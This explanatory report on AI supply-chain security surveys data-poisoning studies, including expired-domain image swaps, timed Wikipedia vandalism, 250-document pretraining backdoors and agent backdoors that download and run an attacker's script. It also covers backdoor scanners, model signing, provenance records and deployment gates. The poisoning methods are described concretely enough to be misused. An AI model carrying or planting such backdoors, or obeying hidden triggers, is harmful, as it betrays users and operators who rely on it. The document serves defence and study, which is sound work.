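After an intrusion like this one, the hub should be especially wary of the log of changes. An intruder that can issue valid tokens can act under another identity, and the log will show that identity's name. The hub would have to compare the changes with something the intruder didn't control, such as the model owners' own account of what they uploaded that weekend.

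Logs also have to be readable. The intruder compressed and scrambled the data it sent, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face found the rest after working out the key. It also recovered some of the intruder's own logs from an outside server, which helped it reconstruct about 17,600 actions, but a hub can't count on getting such logs.

The main weakness of the finding is that it comes from the company that was attacked. OpenAI contributed to the account, and Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists, but noze noted that no independent forensic confirmation had appeared. Still, there is no particular reason to doubt the conclusion. The account includes times and commands, which make it much easier to contradict than a short denial, and in it Hugging Face admitted some embarrassing mistakes.

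Users can check part of it themselves. A commit identifier on Hugging Face is a hash of the repository's contents and earlier history. For a large file such as the weights, the repository holds the file's hash and the hub stores the file separately. If the insurer pinned its model before 9 July and kept the hash of the weights, it can download the same version again and check it against a hash the intruder never touched. Thousands of users could do this for a popular model, so a swapped file would be hard to hide from all of them. If hardly anyone had downloaded the model, the hub's own records may be the only evidence.

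## How much poisoned data does it take to change a model?

Comparing hashes can expose a file that someone swapped at a hub or on its way to a cloud platform. It won't help the insurer if the attacker poisoned the training data, because the laboratory then signs and publishes the poisoned model in good faith, and the hashes match. An attacker can do this without access to the laboratory by putting text or images where its data collectors will pick them up.

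In the best-known experiment, about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. It is much less certain that such a backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into a product.

### Web addresses that changed hands

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider could get poisoned data into a training set. For copyright, privacy and storage reasons, the publishers of many large image datasets distribute only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. If a domain's owner stops renewing it, anyone can register the domain and put a different image at the old address.

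In 2023, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% (about 40,000) of the roughly 400 million images listed in LAION-400M for $60 a year. The attacker couldn't change the captions, but could choose images whose existing captions suited the attack. Researchers simulated this on their own machines by replacing 1,000 such images (0.00025% of the dataset) and training a model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time.

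People were still downloading these old lists. The researchers bought expired domains listed in ten datasets, served only error pages, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because developers usually train on its official snapshots. At the time of the study, these came out twice a month and covered the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could estimate when the snapshot would reach an article, usually to within about half an hour, and vandalise the article just before. Even if editors soon undid the damage, the snapshot would keep it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English articles, though they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below that.

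### Which publishers added hashes

A publisher can stop the expired-domain attack by listing a hash for every image, so that users can discard any image that has changed. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also gave the most popular download tool an option to check the hashes. But three datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes. Two older face datasets had them, but almost none of the third-party download programs for those datasets checked the hashes.

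The check also discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Enforcing the check would have removed 62% of the images still online, probably mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded them.

A hash also doesn't reveal tampering that happened before it was computed, as with the letters poisoned while the vendor still had them. COYO-700M, another list of images, took nearly a year to collect. On the day of its release in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000. If the publisher had downloaded every image again that day to compute the hashes, any image an attacker had already swapped would have received an official hash. Similarly, hashing a vandalised Wikipedia snapshot doesn't reveal the vandalism.

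A delay would be more effective for Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues suggest holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it, much like the waiting period for software packages. They estimate that, of the vandalism editors eventually catch, about 50% is reverted within five minutes and 90% within a day.

### The experiment with 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) measured how much poisoned data an attacker would need to change a model during pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study.

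Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text. The trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, came next, followed by 400 to 900 random tokens (words or pieces of words, the units in which a model processes text). A model that learned from these documents should write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input and behave normally otherwise.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, so the smallest got 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in this text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice as much text, to separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of clean data. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

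The researchers tested each model on 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and measured the perplexity, or unpredictability, of what it wrote next. Gibberish has very high perplexity. According to Anthropic, a rise of 50 already indicates clear deterioration. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at all four model sizes. The same models wrote normally without the trigger, so the poison had not damaged their writing in general. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every size.

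The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or one in about 620,000. The share was about 22 times as high for the smallest model, at 0.0035%, but the attack worked no better on it.

### Why a fixed number is worse than a percentage

If 250 poisoned documents are enough for both the smallest and the largest model in this experiment, a larger training set helps the attacker, because it draws on more websites where an attacker could plant poisoned documents. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. If the attack needed that share, large models would be fairly safe, because it would take about 155,000 poisoned documents to attack the largest model here, compared with 7,000 for the smallest.

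It also raises the standard for filters. If an attacker plants 25,000 poisoned documents, a filter that removes 99% of them still lets 250 through.

The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data to make GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, switch from English to German at a trigger. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar number for a more harmful backdoor, which made models comply with requests they should refuse. Poisoning 90 of 4,500 training examples (2%) produced a success rate above 90%.

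This is the more worrying result for the insurer because it buys its claims letters from a vendor, where one dishonest labeler could alter 90 letters in an afternoon. Fraud detection is a different task, so an attack might need more or fewer altered letters, but there is no reason to think that adding more honest letters would protect the insurer.

The pretraining result has important limits. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which is a low-stakes behaviour, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that insert vulnerable code or get around safety rules. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, fewer than the leading models have, and nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for those. The researchers also tested the models straight after pretraining, before the further training a commercial model would get.

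### Getting the documents in

Anthropic argues that getting a particular page into a training set has always been harder for an attacker than producing enough documents. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could simply make it longer.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on web pages. They worked with pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and multiplied three probabilities:

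- **The page has comments.** They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages.
- **The comment survives conversion to plain text.** This happened in 71.9% of cases.
- **The page passes the filters.** Only 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the rules and classifiers that screen for language and quality.

The product is 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the training set has to try about 190,000 pages. But the attacker can skip pages that have no comments, which leaves roughly 6,300 comments to post. An automated program could easily post that many, although some sites would block it. The team only simulated the attack and posted nothing on real websites.

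An attacker may not be able to backdoor a model with 6,300 comments. The simulated comments averaged 38 words and read like ordinary questions and answers, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 experiment contained hundreds of random tokens. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removes gibberish but preserves about two-thirds of false claims.

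### Whether the backdoor survives later training

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They usually start with examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then use pairs of better and worse answers (preference training). Poisoned web pages would matter much less if this training removed backdoors.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a behaviour far more dangerous than producing gibberish in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining data of three small models, then used clean data to train each one as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. One trigger was a string of unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file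 path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up in a user's own request.

Most of the successful poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing. For example, a note about a software change might state as fact that a certain path calls for a certain command. These statements worked much better than documents that imitated conversations with an agent. With the file-path trigger and the largest model, their success rate was 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for the imitation conversations. The imitation conversations are also much easier to spot, so filtering training data is less likely to catch the more effective poison.

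The table compares the results on persistence. The percentages measure different things, so they show only whether a backdoor or bias largely survived.

| Experiment | When the poison entered | Clean training afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 6.9 billion weights | Pretraining | Examples that contradicted the backdoor | Almost nothing |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Fine-tuning | At least 100 such examples | Success below 30% |
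| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Fine-tuning | Preference training | The trigger stopped working |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion weights | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.6 points of a 19-point bias towards a brand |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights, file-path trigger | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and practice on command-line tasks | 92.7% success |

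Hu and colleagues counted a prompt toward the 92.7% if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries. The average success rate on a single try could be as low as 8%, which would still be alarming in an agent that handles hundreds of requests a day.

This result also took a lot of poison, roughly 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the training data. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the punctuation trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 tries each, in a single training run. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't test whether a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough for a harmful command.

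Clean training can weaken a poisoned behaviour without covering it. Ordinary chat training removed most of the brand bias, though nobody had targeted it. Coverage could still explain the other results, since the training in the first three rows covered the same behaviour as the backdoor, while the agent's clean training never corrected the false "fact" about file paths. The effect of model size also varied between studies, with the agent backdoor growing stronger in larger models and the brand bias fading more. Neither a developer nor an attacker can be sure whether the effects of poisoned data will survive safety training.

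### Searching for a backdoor in a finished model

The insurer has the weights of its model, so it can at least look for a backdoor. It can't do this with a model it uses only through a provider's online service.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger. It works because language models tend to memorise parts of their training data, and this tendency seems especially strong for poisoned examples. When the scanner prompts a model with the special markers that normally structure a conversation, the model often produces fragments of the poisoned text. The scanner then tries these fragments as triggers and looks for unusual effects inside the model and in its output. An approximate trigger is often enough, because many backdoors also respond to part of the trigger phrase.

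*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These results are promising, but with so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. Even at a rate of 1%, the scanner would wrongly flag about 20,000 of the two million models on Hugging Face.

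Microsoft tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion weights and acknowledges that it works less well when the output varies. Triggers that depend on meaning are probably harder still to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind one step of the scanner, not the whole scanner, on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

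In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They assumed the defender knows which bad behaviour to look for but has no training data and no clean model to compare with. Their simplest method tried about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. Three other, more sophisticated search methods never found it.

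However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of candidates. A defender could try every token in a model's vocabulary on its own, but 24,000 tokens can form nearly 14 trillion three-token phrases. A high score also doesn't prove that somebody planted a trigger. In one model, 97% of random tokens caused the bad behaviour. Hughes and colleagues treat such a weak model as suspicious in itself. That is sensible, but the model could also just be badly trained.

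Detection is easier for someone who already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal patterns in two test models separated prompts containing a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, and that suppressing some internal features blocked the backdoor. This could help a developer repair a model after discovering an attack. However, some poison has no trigger, and *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that searching for triggers is useless against it.

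Given these gaps, Hu and colleagues recommend watching what a deployed agent does and asking a person to approve risky commands. That suits an agent, but the insurer's fraud model only returns a score, and a wrong score looks like any other. The insurer's staff would do better to review a random sample of the letters the model accepts, as well as any groups of accepted letters with the same odd wording.

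### What dataset records add

If a reviewer notices that the model accepts every letter with a certain phrase, the insurer has to find the source of that behavior. It needs a record, in any format, of where each letter came from, when it arrived and who labeled it, along with a list of the models trained on each version of the dataset. A hash of the whole dataset doesn't provide this information.

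Suppose the staff search the training letters for the phrase and find 80 that contain it, all from one labeler. They can then check that labeler's other letters instead of rereading the whole collection. Hashes also show whether the stored letters are still the ones the model trained on, or whether someone has since deleted the evidence.

The insurer can exclude that labeler's work from all its datasets and identify every other model trained on it. But deleting the letters does not change a model already trained on them.

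The insurer can affordably repeat its fine-tuning without the suspect letters, starting from a copy of the model that was never trained on them. If the poison was in the laboratory's pretraining web pages, only the laboratory can remove it properly, and the insurer may have to switch to another model. The insurer could also continue training its model on clean letters. In one of the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, training on 100,000 clean examples reduced the backdoor almost to zero, but the insurer would have to test its own model with the trigger phrase before trusting the result.

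On the open web, the recorded source of a text can mislead, because it is usually a respectable website even when a stranger wrote the text in a comment there. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find text added later. Developers could do all of this before training, even if nobody has noticed a problem or knows what the poison looks like.

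### Experiments and real attacks

The researchers in these studies ran experiments or simulations, poisoning only their own models and copies of data. Carlini and colleagues also looked for real attacks by searching two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In one, they checked every domain with more than ten images and found a single match, which a speculator had bought and filled with advertisements. In the other, LAION-400M, they found no sign of an attack.

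That search covered only data up to 2022 and only one method of poisoning, so it is weak evidence of what attackers have done since. The malicious models that researchers have caught on Hugging Face used pickle files, Python code, scripts and chat templates, which are all easier to make than a poisoned training set and much easier to find. If someone has planted a working backdoor through training data, the model's owner may well not know. In the agent experiment, poisoned and clean models scored about the same on tests of general ability.

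## How are the origin and integrity of a model recorded and checked?

Searching a finished model for backdoors is unreliable, so its users depend heavily on records of where it came from. The most basic record is a signed list of the model's files. Without this list, nobody can be sure which model the other records describe, though it doesn't show how the model was trained.

### A signed list of files

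Suppose the insurer's fine-tuned fraud model consists of three files. Before the insurer releases it, a program computes the SHA-256 hash of each file and writes the results into a list called a manifest. The hashes here are invented and shortened from 64 characters to eight.

| File | Contents | Hash in the manifest | Hash after one byte changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | Weights, 16 GB | 9f3a61c2… | 9f3a61c2… |
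| `tokenizer.json` | Rules for splitting text into tokens | 41d07be8… | 41d07be8… |
| `config.json` | Settings | c85e12f4… | 07b9d36a… |

The changed byte is in the configuration, which sets the score above which the system flags a letter as fraud. Somebody has raised that score from 0.5 to 0.9 by changing the "5" to a "9". The weights are untouched, but the insurer will now miss many fraudulent letters. The configuration's hash will differ from the old one in about 60 of its 64 characters on average, while the other two hashes stay the same, so the insurer can also see which file changed.

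The insurer signs the manifest rather than each file. If each file had its own signature, an attacker could combine the current weights with a genuine configuration file from an older release, and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as a reason not to sign files individually. Signing the whole model as a single block would prevent such mixing, but a user who needed only some files would have to download and hash them all. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) points out that a manifest lets a user check just the safetensors files in a repository that also contains pickles.

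In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for such signatures called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the signature is stored in a separate file, so it works with any model format and leaves the model's files unchanged. This separate file contains the manifest, the signature over it, and whatever a user needs to check the signature, such as a certificate.

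To verify the model, the insurer's program would:

1. check that the signer is the one the insurer expects;
2. check that the signature matches the manifest;
3. compute the hash of every model file on disk;
4. compare these hashes with the ones in the manifest.

Step 4 detects the change if an attacker alters only `config.json`. If the attacker also updates the manifest to match, the signature no longer matches and step 2 fails. An attacker who signs the new manifest with another key will pass steps 2 to 4, so the insurer will miss the attack if it skips step 1.

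Missing files also count as changes. After Red Hat signed one of IBM's Granite models and deleted its `config.json`, the check failed. However, the software can ignore chosen files. An example in Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation leaves out the README file and anything belonging to Git, the version-control system. Leaving those out is harmless enough, but anyone can alter an ignored file without causing the check to fail, so the insurer should never ignore Python code or a chat template.

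A valid signature doesn't show that a model is current, so a malicious hub could send users last year's version, flaws included, with its genuine signature. The Coalition for Secure AI writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model. This is true if users verify the signature, but sending an old version requires no alteration. The insurer can prevent this by recording the manifest's hash when it approves a model and accepting only a manifest with that hash.

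Large models take time to hash. At one gigabyte per second, the insurer's 16 GB of weights would take 16 seconds, and a one-terabyte model almost 17 minutes. The OMS software can divide large files into pieces and hash them in parallel. Time is a bigger problem than memory, because a program can hash a file piece by piece and so avoid loading the whole model into memory, which Red Hat warns is necessary to check a single signature over it. The time matters because the Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking a model just before loading it as well as after downloading it. A service that starts new containers whenever it gets busy would repeat the check each time, and its operators might be tempted to turn it off.

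### Stored keys and login identities

The traditional way to sign a model is with a stored private key. This is simple and works offline, but the key may stay in use for years. Anyone who copies it can sign models as the insurer, and the insurer may never find out. A hardware device that signs without releasing the key makes copying much harder, and the OMS software supports such devices.

Managing keys is also a chore. Hugging Face let developers sign uploads with their own keys, but Chaudhuri and colleagues reported in 2024 that few did, probably for this reason.

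Sigstore is an open-source service that replaces the stored key with a login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a training job would use it:

1. The job proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority. A person can do this by logging in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and a job on Google Cloud can use its service account.
2. The authority issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that identity. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model.
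3. The job signs the manifest, and Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in a public log.
4. The job stores the certificate with the model, along with proof that the log contains the entry.

Nobody needs to keep the temporary key. A user can still verify the model years later, because the log entry shows that the model was signed before the certificate expired.

The user has to state which identity and login provider to expect. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to require a signature from `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`. Users should get that address from IBM's own site, not from the page where they downloaded the model.

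Sigstore removes the long-lived key, but an attacker who takes over the insurer's service account can still get a valid certificate and sign as the insurer. Sigstore's append-only log makes this harder to hide, because Sigstore can't change or delete entries. If an attacker signs a model as the insurer, the insurer's identity appears in the log, and a monitoring program can raise an alarm. Signing with a stolen long-lived key leaves no such trace. The log only helps if somebody reads it, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) documentation advises signers to watch for their own names.

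Users can check the log's completeness themselves. The log is a Merkle tree, in which a program hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains at the top. Altering any old entry would change the top hash. Proving that an entry is in the tree requires only one neighbouring hash per level, or about 30 hashes for a billion entries, since 2^30 is slightly more than a billion.

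Competitors can also see from a public log when a company signs a model and under which identity. The insurer could run a private copy of Sigstore for its in-house models, but then outsiders couldn't watch the log, and the insurer would have to guard against its own administrators.

### Statements about how the model was made

A signed manifest doesn't show whether the insurer trained the model on clean or poisoned letters. The insurer needs attestations to record the training.

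The Coalition for Secure AI describes three kinds of claim that a producer can sign. An integrity claim gives a model's hash, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim covers anything else, such as a test score. A user decides whether to trust the signer and then checks the signature. If a signer turns out to have lied, users can stop trusting that signer's other claims.

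in-toto, an open-source framework for recording the steps in a supply chain, provides a common format for these claims. An in-toto statement identifies an artifact by its hash, names the type of claim, and then gives the details, which in-toto calls the predicate. Because the hash is part of the signed statement, nobody can take the test results of a good model and attach them to a different one.

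A provenance statement for the insurer's model might contain the following:

- Artifact: fraud-model 3.2, manifest hash 5be2…
- Trained by: the insurer's training service, from 09:12 to 15:40 on 2 November 2026
- Base model: the laboratory's model, manifest hash a41c…
- Data: claims letters, version 7, hash d390…
- Code: training script at commit 6e08…, in the container with hash 77ac…
- Settings: learning rate, batch size and random seed

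*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) has a similar list that also includes the processor type, the driver versions and a hash of the training log.

How much to trust a provenance statement depends on who wrote it and whether they could have falsified it. SLSA grades this in levels and lists the requirements on its *Build* page. Each level includes the requirements of the level below.

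| Level | The producer must | The build platform must | The user must |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a consistent process and distribute the provenance | Automatically record who built the artifact, how, and from what main input | Nothing specified |
| 2 | Use a hosted platform that meets level 2 | Generate and sign the provenance itself | Check that the provenance is authentic |
| 3 | Use a hosted platform that meets level 3 | Prevent runs from influencing one another, even within one project, and keep the signing secrets out of reach of steps the user defines | Nothing further |

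At level 2, the training platform signs the provenance record, so an engineer can no longer train a model on a laptop and make up its provenance. But the engineer's training script runs on that same platform and may be able to access the signing key. SLSA states that forging provenance at this level "may be easy to perform". Level 3 prevents the script from accessing the key. It also prevents one job from tampering with another, which matters in AI because training jobs often share cached data and packages. Even at level 3, a platform can produce accurate provenance for a malicious artifact, as happened in the TanStack compromise.

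SLSA rates each artifact separately from its dependencies. If the insurer's fine-tuning process meets level 3, the resulting model is rated level 3 even if the base model has no provenance. This is a serious gap for a fine-tuned model, because nearly all the information in its weights comes from the base model.

The inputs also have to be captured, and Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to do it. Data-loading libraries can record what they load, but engineers may read files without using them. Low-level logs record all file access, but matching each file to its dataset is hard. The most reliable method is a sandbox that gives a job only the inputs on its declared list and records each one. The insurer's fine-tuning job could run in such a sandbox fairly easily because it reads only one model and one dataset. Laboratory engineers who add data during a months-long run would have to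 change how they work.

SLSA also lets a platform create the provenance afterwards, through a reproducible build. Few models are reproducible, so their users usually have to trust the platform that observed the original run.

### The bill of materials

A bill of materials can cover a whole system instead of one artifact. When someone finds a flaw in a package, the insurer can look up which of its systems contain that package.

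In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of experts from the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published a list of minimum elements for AI bills of materials. It has 50 elements in seven groups, none of them mandatory. An abridged bill for the insurer might look like this:

| Group (number of elements) | What it covers | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata (10) | The bill itself | Written by the insurer's platform team, 2 November 2026, after the build; signed |
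| System-level properties (9) | The system as a whole and how data moves through it | Claims checker 3.2; takes letters, returns a score; doesn't reuse letters for training |
| Models (13) | Each model's identity, origin, training and limits | fraud-model 3.2, SHA-256 hash 5be2…; fine-tuned from the laboratory's model a41c…; English letters only |
| Dataset properties (10) | Each dataset's origin, content, sensitivity and licence | Claims letters, hash d390…; bought from the vendor; contains personal data |
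| Infrastructure (2) | Software and hardware needed to run the system | Container 77ac… and its packages; link to a hardware list |
| Security properties (4) | Protective measures, certifications and known flaws | No internet access; safetensors only; link to a list of vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators (2) | Security tests and day-to-day operation | Result of a test with manipulated letters; 99.9% uptime |

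The metadata group records the bill's author separately from the producer of the item the bill describes. In this example, the insurer wrote the base model's entry but could only copy what the laboratory had published.

Some elements have loose requirements. Someone who writes a bill without having the model file can enter the hash as "unknown", which will usually happen when a provider runs the model as an online service. Several elements can be links to documentation. A signature on the bill covers the link but not the linked page, so the page can change later without invalidating the signature. Storing a copy of the page and its hash would fix this.

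The working group warns that a bill of materials isn't enough to protect a supply chain, and that organisations have to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. A bill also needs to be accurate. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that tools for generating ordinary software bills often disagree about the same software. The paper's design for AI bills adds the hash of each output, such as a table or a set of predictions, so that an auditor can tell which recorded system produced it.

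### Records for datasets

The G7 list includes a version element for systems and models but not for datasets. That omission is strange, given how often datasets change, and the insurer should add a version element for them.

The insurer's record for version 7 of the claims letters could show that the vendor supplied 120,000 letters on 3 March 2026 and that the vendor's staff labeled them. It would also identify, by commit, the script the insurer used to remove 8,000 duplicates and mask the customers' names. The licence allows the insurer to train models on the letters but not to pass them on. The record would also include the hash of the remaining 112,000 letters.

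Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend treating the result of each transformation as a separate dataset, with its own record and a link to the original. If the insurer later finds that the masking script deleted the wrong words, it can go back to the original letters. Google gives every version of a dataset a unique identifier. Its loading libraries use these identifiers, so Google can trace a training job to the exact version the job read.

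A single hash shows whether the dataset has changed, but not what changed. The insurer could instead hash each letter and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, like the one in Sigstore's log. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of 112,000 letters would take up 3.6 megabytes, and proving that a particular letter was in the training set would take 17 hashes from the tree. For ten billion web pages, the page hashes would take up 320 gigabytes. In 2024 Google was still considering how much detail to record, from a dataset's address to a structure that covers every example.

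Data that changes constantly, such as an insurer's live claims database, has no fixed hash. The insurer would have to save a snapshot for each training run and hash the snapshot.

### A platform that writes the records

Engineers who write all these records by hand will make mistakes, and a dishonest one could lie. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype training platform, from Ghent University and the research institute imec, that creates the records automatically. It observes each training job and signs a bill of materials for it.

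An engineer submits a model, a dataset and settings such as the number of passes through the data. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and hashes the inputs and the results, including the logs and test scores. It puts the hashes in a signed in-toto record and links that record to a signed bill of materials, which also describes the container and any known vulnerabilities in it. Anyone with the platform's public key can check both.

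Creating the records adds little time to training. In a job with five passes through the data, training took 13.1 seconds and producing the bill of materials took another 0.39 seconds, or 3% more. With 100 passes, training took 231 seconds and the bill of materials took 0.38 seconds, or less than 0.2% more. These were small jobs run on a single computer with a consumer graphics card, so the results don't show what would happen with a large language model. The platform would have much more to hash, but at one gigabyte per second, even a terabyte of training data would take only about 17 minutes, which is short compared with a training run that lasts for days.

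AIBoMGen's bigger drawback is that engineers can't run their own code, because it could interfere with the records. It accepts only approved procedures in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, for sorting or scoring images and tables, so the insurer couldn't use it to train a model on letters. Other prototypes avoid this restriction by using special processor hardware to verify the training environment.

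AIBoMGen also signs everything with one key, so anyone who stole that key could forge a record for any model. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that it would not detect a poisoned dataset if the data were in the correct format.

### A gate before deployment

Records offer protection only if something checks them. A deployment gate is a program that checks a model's records to determine whether the model may run. Google has long had one for ordinary software, called Binary Authorization for Borg after the system that manages Google's machines. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, it checks that several people reviewed the code and that an approved system built it, so no single employee can change what runs in production.

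Tan and colleagues propose a similar gate that allows, quarantines or blocks language models. It quarantines a model when the evidence about it is incomplete, and a person then decides what to do. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public hub, in a file format that can run code as it loads. The gate scans the files without loading them, quarantines the model and records what is missing. The team can then convert the model to a safer format or ask for a signature. If the organisation has a sandbox, it can also load the model there, and the gate blocks the model if it tries to contact an outside address.

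For its own fraud models, the insurer could use these rules:

1. Complete all the checks before any program loads the model.
2. Block the model unless the insurer's training service signed the manifest.
3. Block it if any file differs from the manifest, is missing, or isn't listed there.
4. Block pickle files, and any Python code or chat template that nobody has approved.
5. Block it if the provenance names a base model or dataset version that isn't on the approved list. Quarantine it if the provenance is missing or comes from a platform below SLSA level 2.
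6. Quarantine it unless the test team has signed a passing result for this exact manifest in the past 90 days.
7. Quarantine it if the bill of materials is missing or lists a package with a critical flaw that attackers are known to exploit.
8. Require two people to approve any exception or any change to these rules. Exceptions expire after 14 days.

Rule 3 would have stopped the file that Unit 42 swapped during an upload to Vertex AI if the gate had checked the copy in the serving container. A model trained on the vendor's poisoned letters would probably pass all eight rules, because the dataset was on the approved list and the test team didn't know the trigger.

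Models from outside need a different second rule that names the laboratory's signing identity. If the laboratory doesn't sign its models, the insurer can review one version, sign its own manifest for it and accept only that version. This ensures that the version in service is the one the insurer reviewed, but it doesn't prove who made the model.

It is not yet clear how well such a gate would work in practice. Tan and colleagues have published a design and a test plan, but no measurements. They intend to measure the delay, the number of harmless models the gate stops and how often staff ask for exceptions. The number of exceptions may matter most, since people who have to release ten harmless models from quarantine every day will soon start approving models without checking them. Their planned measure of coverage is less convincing because it counts a step in an attack as covered if it triggers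 at least one rule, even if a tired reviewer still has to make the decision.

### Converted and merged models

To save memory, many people run a quantized copy of a model, which stores each weight with fewer bits, instead of the files that the laboratory signed. At four bits per weight instead of 16, the insurer's 16 GB model would shrink to about 4 GB. Its weight files would all have new hashes, so the laboratory's signature would no longer cover them. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif lists quantization among the stages at which someone could tamper with a model or substitute another.

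Whoever converts a model can sign a statement that gives the hash of the original, the program used and the hash of the result. Users then have to trust that person as well as the laboratory that trained the model. But conversion takes much less computation than training, and repeating it with the same version of the program will often produce the same file. A user can therefore download the signed original and convert it themselves, or repeat somebody else's conversion and compare the hashes.

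A merged model combines the weights of several others, so its record should list all of them. If one of them has no provenance, part of the merged model has none either. The Coalition for Secure AI advises organisations to fall back on partial verification when a supplier's records are incomplete. This is practical, but it gives attackers a reason to delete records, because a model with a missing attestation may be treated less strictly than one with a false attestation. If a laboratory normally signs its models, the gate should block an unsigned one instead of quarantining it.

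### Secret data and unchecked claims

Many laboratories don't reveal what they trained their models on, but they could still publish a hash of the dataset, which would commit them to that data without revealing its contents. A regulator or court that later inspected the dataset could use the hash to check that the laboratory hadn't replaced the data since publishing it. Until then, outsiders such as insurers can't tell from the hash whether the data was clean or legally obtained.

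If the laboratory publishes a hash for every document, anyone with a copy of a book could hash it and check whether the result is in the list. The laboratory can prevent this by adding a secret random value to each document before hashing it, and later disclosing that value only to an auditor.

The hardest problem is that a signature can be valid even when the signed statement is false. If a laboratory signs the claim "we removed all personal data", an insurer can tell who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether anyone checked it. A signature is also good evidence that the producer released the model if it turns out to be defective, so the Coalition for Secure AI is surely wrong to state that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when something fails.

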